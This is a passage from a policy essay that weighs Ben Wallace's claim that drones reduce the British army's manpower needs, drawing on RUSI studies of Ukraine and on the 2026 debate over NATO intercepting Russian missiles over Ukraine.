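5. Infantry go in with tanks and armoured carriers to clear the position, and fresh infantry replace them and dig new trenches.

Few infantry may make the assault, but the force also includes everyone who took part in the earlier steps. Watling estimated that a battalion sending one company to attack would probably need another battalion of supporting troops and equipment. If the company has 100 soldiers and the supporting force is as large as the British battalion of 561, there are more than five people in support for each attacker. This ratio is rough, because Watling withheld exact numbers to protect Ukrainian units, and the support includes gunners and engineers as well as drone crews.

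Drones might still save manpower by reducing casualties, which would leave an army with fewer soldiers to replace. Two Ukrainian commanders told Watling that successful attacks using this method lost about 5% of the force on favourable terrain and 10% on unfavourable terrain, while failed assaults without it lost up to 50%. The comparison is unfair, though, because successful attacks usually lose fewer soldiers than failed ones, whatever the method. The artillery and armour also helped keep losses down.

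Automation could further reduce the number of soldiers needed. War on the Rocks' *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* accepts that two people could oversee the firing of an entire anti-tank platoon's worth of robots, but argues that this moves people into the support company without reducing the total. A guest commentary published by RUSI argues for letting one operator control many drones, because NATO countries may lack the people or training capacity to give each drone its own pilot. Suppose four drones each need a pilot and two other people, making twelve in all. If one pilot can control all four, the total falls by only a quarter, to nine.

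One person can fly four drones only if software does more of the flying, and Ukrainian operators do not yet trust it to. A weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", which steers a drone onto its target in the last stage of flight, if they could keep their video link. He said it was far less effective against most targets. Operators find it useful against things with a regular outline, such as antennas and other drones. Better software would weaken the case against Wallace, but he was defending the size of an army in 2023.

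The study by Watling and Tollast is the closest evidence on the British army, because it starts from a British battalion. They look for trade-offs within existing formations, so every new drone operator has to come from another job. If the battalion moved 60 people to drone teams, for example, it would have 11% fewer for everything else. RUSI suggests converting part of the battalion's reconnaissance force, while keeping its snipers' skills in concealment and observation, and warns against giving up infantry, mortars or anti-tank weapons. This is good evidence that a battalion with drones should not be smaller, but it doesn't settle how many battalions Britain needs, which is closer to what Baron was asking.

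### Casualties, empty ground and robots

An estimate in RUSI's *Unshackling Training with Drones in the Army* attributes 80% of all casualties in the war to drones, with the caveat that artillery would probably play a larger part on the Ukrainian side if Ukraine had enough suitable ammunition. The drones' share depends on how many casualties other weapons cause. If drones cause 80 casualties and other weapons cause 20, the drones' share is 80%. If more shells raise the other weapons' total to 80, the share falls to half, even though drones are as deadly as before. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft should therefore expect a different figure. The share also doesn't measure how many people it took to inflict those casualties.

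Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, agreed in 2025 that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses of both soldiers and vehicles. He added that minefields were holding the Russian army back, while artillery, missiles and glide bombs were forcing it to spread out. Without those weapons, he argued, Russia would find it much easier to protect itself from drones.

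The small number of soldiers at the front seems to be better support for Wallace, but it understates how many people it takes to hold the ground. Ukrainian planners speak of a contested zone, usually about 15 kilometres across, and an area extending up to 30 kilometres beyond it from which the enemy's drones and guns can affect the fighting. Inside the contested zone, infantry hide in positions of two or three people, and large numbers rarely fight in one place. They are so few partly because a bigger group would be hard to hide and supply. Many of the people who support them are further back, so a count of soldiers at the front leaves them out.

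The infantry also make the drones more effective. Watling reported that most FPV kills happen within 3 kilometres either side of Ukraine's foremost positions, because Russian attacks on pilots have pushed them back and shortened their reach. If the infantry withdrew, the pilots would probably have to withdraw too, and could not strike as far forward.

Ground robots already do some of the most dangerous work in this zone, carrying supplies forward and bringing out the wounded. Drivers control them from the brigade's rear, which spares soldiers the journey, although a maintenance team still has to dig in near the front.

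In November 2026 a Russian unit released footage which it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots, without infantry, attacking its positions near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* reported that 18 carried pairs of anti-tank weapons, two had automatic grenade launchers and eight carried about 20 kilograms of explosives each. The attack failed, and the Russians claimed to have destroyed the robots. They had reason to exaggerate the attacking force, but this appears to be the first time Ukraine has sent a platoon-sized group of robots to assault a position alone.

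The failed attack may still have saved lives if the alternative was to send soldiers, but it did not show whether robots can hold a position, because they never captured one. Ukraine's Third Army Corps, which reportedly made the attack, had done much better earlier in 2026 in Operation Vivaldi, which retook up to 250 square kilometres with the help of many drones and robots. Soldiers presumably took part in Vivaldi, since Forces News described the later attack as the first of its kind without infantry. Vivaldi is therefore better evidence for combining robots with infantry than for replacing infantry with robots.

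### Bronk's case for artillery and air power

Wallace had paired cheap drones with accurate artillery. By 2025 some people in Western countries wanted to go further and replace older weapons with drones. Defense News (2025) described the temptation to build $500 drones instead of $5 million tanks. At those prices, one tank costs as much as 10,000 drones. The main argument against this in Bronk's essay is that Russia has the world's best defences against drones. Its forces have jammers, modified infantry weapons and short-range air defences at every level, and in most cases only a small fraction of the drones Ukraine launches reach their targets.

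Bronk thought Russia's defences against drones had improved because Ukraine's dependence on drones let Russia concentrate on countering them. Russia set up a dedicated drone centre, Rubicon, in the summer of 2024, and casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose quickly in the spring and summer of 2025. Such losses directly affect troop numbers, because an army must train replacements for the operators it loses.

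He also pointed out that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground, although it had made more than two million FPV drones in 2024 and aimed to make 4.5 million drones in 2025. This is his weakest argument, because Ukraine might have lost far more without the drones, and Bronk himself gave them much of the credit for preventing breakthroughs. But his account does show that drones did not make up for shortages of soldiers and ammunition. Many Ukrainian commanders still valued artillery and anti-tank missiles for stopping an assault, because these weapons act faster than FPV drones and are more likely to destroy a vehicle.

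Bronk would rather NATO spent its money on gaining control of the air. A guided bomb costing $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy an armoured vehicle or a command post, and one jet can drop several in a flight. Cheap drones would help by drawing the fire of Russian air defences so that better weapons could get past them. He told Forces News that drones were "not a replacement for your high-end weapon systems". The price of the bomb excludes the aircraft, and the plan works only if NATO can first suppress Russian air defences. Bronk did not count the people needed to operate the weapons he compared, so his essay offers little evidence on whether 72,000 soldiers are enough.

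Both he and Watling doubted that NATO should copy Ukraine's army. Watling noted that NATO was preparing forces to retake ground from Russia, whereas most Ukrainian units were trying to wear the Russians down while defending. Wallace's claim is weakest when it comes to retaking ground, since he says himself that soldiers have to go in and stay there.

Drones were still central to the argument about British defence spending in June 2026. Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, called the emphasis on uncrewed systems "a bold bet on technological solutions" that left no margin for error unless Britain bought and introduced the systems quickly. His comment appeared in an Economist article listed as RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026).

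## Wallace's remarks since leaving office, 2023 to 2026

Wallace has commented on Ukraine regularly since he left the Ministry of Defence at the end of August 2023, but few of his articles and interviews are about drones. In most of them he presses Western governments for more weapons and money. In a typical example, Forces News' *UK momentum towards Ukraine is dropping back, says former defence secretary*, from November 2024, he complains that Britain has "started to drop back into the pack" of Ukraine's supporters. Drones feature prominently in only two later pieces, a plan for besieging Crimea in October 2025 and an interview about air defence in September 2026.

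By then he had a financial interest in defence technology. He became a partner at the fund manager Boka Capital in October 2024, according to *Wallace, Ben*, a register kept by ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* describes a paid role running a fund for defence and security companies in fields such as AI, sensors and software.

### More soldiers as well as more drones

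In a Telegraph column at the start of October 2023, Wallace argued that Ukraine would win if its allies delivered the weapons it needed in time. Ukraine's summer counteroffensive had started slowly, and he reminded doubters that Western analysts and governments had also underestimated the country before the invasion, as European Pravda's *Former UK Defence Secretary Urges West to Promptly Provide Ukraine with Everything* (2023) reported. As examples of success, he cited anti-tank missiles, Storm Shadow missiles and a young Ukrainian who had a week to learn a weapon that takes British soldiers months, then used it to shoot down two helicopters.

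According to Obozrevatel's *This war can be won* (2023), Wallace pointed out in his October column that the average Ukrainian soldier at the front was over 40, and suggested that Ukraine reassess how many people it mobilised, as Britain had in 1939 and 1941. Eleven weeks earlier, in July, he had told MPs that drones let a Ukrainian commander dominate ground without mass. The statements are compatible, since in July he was defending what Britain could afford and in October he was discussing what Ukraine needed to win. But he clearly did not believe that drones had made up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers.

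After leaving Parliament, Wallace said on the podcast The Rest Is Politics that Ukraine should have mobilised its 18- to 28-year-olds, asked Europe to train them, and sent them home to wait for a call-up, as reported in Forces News' *Wallace*. He also said Britain had had two years in which it could have been "ramping up our production". He had run the Ministry of Defence for most of that time, so some of the criticism applies to him.

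*Ukraine is slowly winning against Putin*, published in late November 2023 in The House, a magazine about Parliament, briefly mentions drones. The online version on PoliticsHome has no byline, but Wallace almost certainly wrote it, because the writer recalls asking the prime minister in June for £2.6 billion in military aid. He says drones and accurate artillery are making it increasingly difficult to mass armour. This claim is more modest than the one he based on the same two weapons in July, and the evidence for it is better. The article also repeats his comparison of Iranian drones with the V-1, and lists drones and electronic warfare among the Ukrainian commander's requests, alongside artillery, training and air defence.

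### A siege of Crimea

In *My plan for ending the Ukraine war*, a Telegraph article of 2 October 2025, Wallace (2025) proposed a campaign against Crimea in which drones were central. He argued that Vladimir Putin cared about Crimea more than any other part of Ukraine, so Ukraine should put it in danger even if that meant taking risks elsewhere. He conceded that invading it would be incredibly difficult, if not impossible. He wanted Ukraine instead to destroy the Kerch bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, and attack the peninsula with drones every day. Supplies would then have to come overland, within range of Ukrainian fire. He also wanted Britain to provide air and sea drones.

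As a minister, Wallace had mostly discussed drones as a way to find guns and hit vehicles near the front. Here he wanted them to change Putin's mind about the whole war, whereas in April 2022 he had reassured MPs that Brimstone was "not strategic". He also called cruise missiles "essentially faster, better drones". The comparison fairly describes how long-range attack drones work, but it leaves out the difference in what the two weapons can destroy. A cheap drone carries a small warhead, and Wallace himself looked to the German Taurus missile as the weapon that might bring down the bridge.

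Daily attacks would also need far more drones than Britain was sending when Wallace was in office. He gave no numbers, but if Ukraine launched 50 long-range drones a day, it would use 18,250 in a year, and the "hundreds" that Sunak promised in May 2023 would last less than three weeks. Wallace thought Ukraine and the West were ahead in drones "for now", a qualification that fits his earlier argument about how fast the two armies adapt.

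The weakest part of the plan is his demand that Ukraine destroy Crimea's water and power supplies. He had called Russia's drone attacks on civilian areas nasty, demoralising and "ultimately desperate". He did not explain why hardship would work better on people in Crimea, who have little influence over Putin. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacking drinking-water installations to deny civilians water. Cutting military supply routes would pressure Russian forces without raising that objection.

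### Shooting down drones on their way to Ukraine

In September 2026, after an incident involving a drone and a train on the Polish-Ukrainian border, Wallace told the Daily Mail that Britain should shoot down Russian drones over Ukraine. According to RIA Novosti's *"Ничто не мешает". В Британии предложили радикальное решение против России* (2026), he said nothing prevented any country from shooting down drones or missiles flying towards Ukraine. RIA Novosti is a Russian state news agency and quoted him in translation, so the exact wording deserves little weight. Mamrov (2026) reported in *Бывший министр обороны Британии призвал перехватывать ракеты и БПЛА над Украиной* that Wallace saw no obstacle in international law to shooting them down.

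He is right on the law, provided Ukraine agrees. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a right of individual and collective self-defence, which means that a state under armed attack may defend itself and other states may use force to help it, even without a treaty of alliance. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that the victim must declare that it is under attack and ask for help. The force must also be necessary and proportionate, and shooting down a missile over the country it is about to hit easily meets that test.

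But a lawful interception could still bring Britain into the war. If British pilots regularly shot down Russian weapons, Britain would probably become a party to the conflict. Its military aircraft and the bases they flew from could then become military targets under the law on how wars are fought. Russia would still have no right to attack them under the separate law on when states may use force, because it started the war, but that would do little to protect the pilots.

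### Radar, aircraft and interceptors

Wallace's proposal would be hard to carry out from outside Ukraine. Cruise missiles and many drones fly low, and the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radars on the ground. A standard approximation gives the greatest distance at which a radar can see a target over flat country:

distance in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres

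A radar 20 metres above the ground can detect a missile flying at 50 metres from about 48 kilometres away. At 800 kilometres per hour, the missile covers that distance in less than four minutes. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 420 kilometres. NATO would therefore need to keep radar aircraft in the air or use data from Ukraine's own sensors.

Missile batteries in Poland could protect only western Ukraine, since Kyiv is more than 450 kilometres from the Polish border. A fighter flying at 900 kilometres per hour would take half an hour to reach Kyiv, and in that time a cruise missile could travel 400 kilometres. To defend Kyiv, jets would have to be patrolling Ukraine before an attack arrived, with tankers to refuel them and other jets ready to take over.

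Fighter jets would also be of little use against ballistic missiles, which Ukraine finds hardest to stop, because these come down too fast for the weapons the jets normally carry. In a Russian raid in August 2026 that killed at least 17 people, Ukraine shot down 98 drones but none of the missiles, according to Forces News' *Wes Streeting meets Zelensky in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine had received a third as many air-defence missiles in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, mainly because the war with Iran had increased demand for them. RUSI's *BBC Today* (2026) adds that the world's stocks of interceptors for ballistic missiles were largely used up. The jets could shoot down cruise missiles and drones, which would let Ukraine save some of its own interceptors.

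Shooting down drones with expensive air-to-air missiles would repeat the bad cost exchange that Wallace described to the Lords in 2022. Britain ordered low-cost drone interceptors in August 2026, but George Allison judged in *UK awards Europe's first low cost drone interceptor deals* that interception was still the layer of British air defence that needed the most improvement. General Sir Richard Barrons told MPs that the investment plan's £790 million for defending Britain itself would mostly pay for better warning of an attack, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK will know of incoming hits but cannot stop most missiles*. Any interceptors that Britain fired over Ukraine would come from a force that has too few to defend Britain.

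### The risk of fighting Russia

Four days before RIA Novosti reported Wallace's remarks, Putin had warned that a NATO contingent in the war zone would mean war with Russia. Wallace had rejected a no-fly zone over Ukraine in the first days of the invasion because of this danger, since British jets would have had to fight Russian ones. His 2026 proposal is narrower because the targets would be drones and missiles, which have no crew and which Russia does not expect to get back. It would still send British pilots into Ukrainian airspace.

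RAF jets set a favourable precedent in April 2024, when they shot down Iranian drones heading for Israel without starting a war between Britain and Iran. However, that attack lasted one night, and Iran has no nuclear weapons. Patrols over Ukraine might go on for years, and would be within reach of Russian air-defence missiles if they flew far enough east. If Russia fired on a patrol, Britain would have to withdraw it or attack the launcher, which might be in Russia.

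It is unclear whether the rest of NATO would then have to help. The alliance's treaty covers attacks on members' territory, on their forces in or over it, and on some forces at sea. A Russian strike on an air base in Poland would count, but the loss of a British jet over Ukraine might not. John Redwood, a former Conservative minister, argued in *Should NATO shoot down Russian planes?* (2025) that no member should risk a clash without being sure that the United States would join the resulting war. He was writing about crewed Russian aircraft near NATO's eastern border, where an interception could kill a pilot. His point about American support also applies to Wallace's idea, because the danger to NATO comes from how Russia responds.

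Moscow had already raised the prospect of retaliation over British help after Ukraine attacked Russia with advanced British drones in August 2026, The National's *UK lacks defences and leadership to see off a war* (2026) reported. Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, replied that British support would not change, according to Lenta.ru's *Бывший глава Минобороны Британии выступил за перехват российских БПЛА* (2026). It would be wrong to treat every such threat as a bluff, because British forces would fire the interceptors themselves, whereas Ukrainians had launched the drones.

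The risk depends heavily on where the jets fly. Over western Ukraine, they would be unlikely to meet a Russian aircraft but would protect few of the cities that Russia attacks most. Farther east, they would save more lives but face more danger.

### Poland's proposal and Streeting's response

The proposal NATO discussed in November 2026 was much more limited than Wallace's. After three Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles entered Polish airspace, Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO countries. Ambassadors discussed this in Brussels on 23 November. Some countries backed it, but the ambassadors made no decision, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *British defense secretary signals support for intercepting Russian missiles over Ukraine* (2026). A year earlier, when Poland shot down Russian drones in its own airspace, RUSI's *Poland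 Shoots Down Russian Drones in its Airspace* (2025) predicted a "pretty significant debate within NATO" over any step that drew the alliance's air power into defending Ukraine.

Poland can justify its proposal as self-defence, whereas Wallace's depends on the right to defend Ukraine. Poland's narrower rule is easier for allies to accept but harder to apply. A missile aimed at Lviv, in western Ukraine, may fly towards Poland for most of its journey, and a cruise missile can change course. At 800 kilometres per hour, it covers the last 100 kilometres before the border in seven and a half minutes. If commanders wait until they are certain of its course, it may already have crossed. If they fire earlier, they will sometimes be defending Ukraine rather than Poland.

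Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said on 2 December that Poland could intercept missiles heading for its airspace if it first agreed this with Kyiv, and that the decision was Poland's. The remarks that The New Voice of Ukraine reported included no promise of American help if Russia retaliated. The next day Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, called the proposal a potentially very confrontational step.

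Streeting, the British defence secretary, then told The i Paper that the incursion was "extremely serious" and looked like "a deliberate provocation by Moscow" to divide the alliance. He wanted European allies to consider together how to strengthen air defences and directly help Ukraine protect its airspace. Corbett and Lynch (2026) reported in *Streeting says Poland is right amid call to shoot down missiles* that he had signalled he "could back" intercepting missiles and drones that threatened NATO territory. Some headlines presented this as outright support.

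His reported remarks did not commit British jets or missile batteries, and they left open whether Britain would act without agreement from the whole alliance. He also did not endorse Wallace's broader idea of stopping weapons aimed only at Ukraine. There is no sign that Wallace prompted the debate. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, had called for interceptions over Ukraine on 7 August, more than five weeks before the Daily Mail interview.
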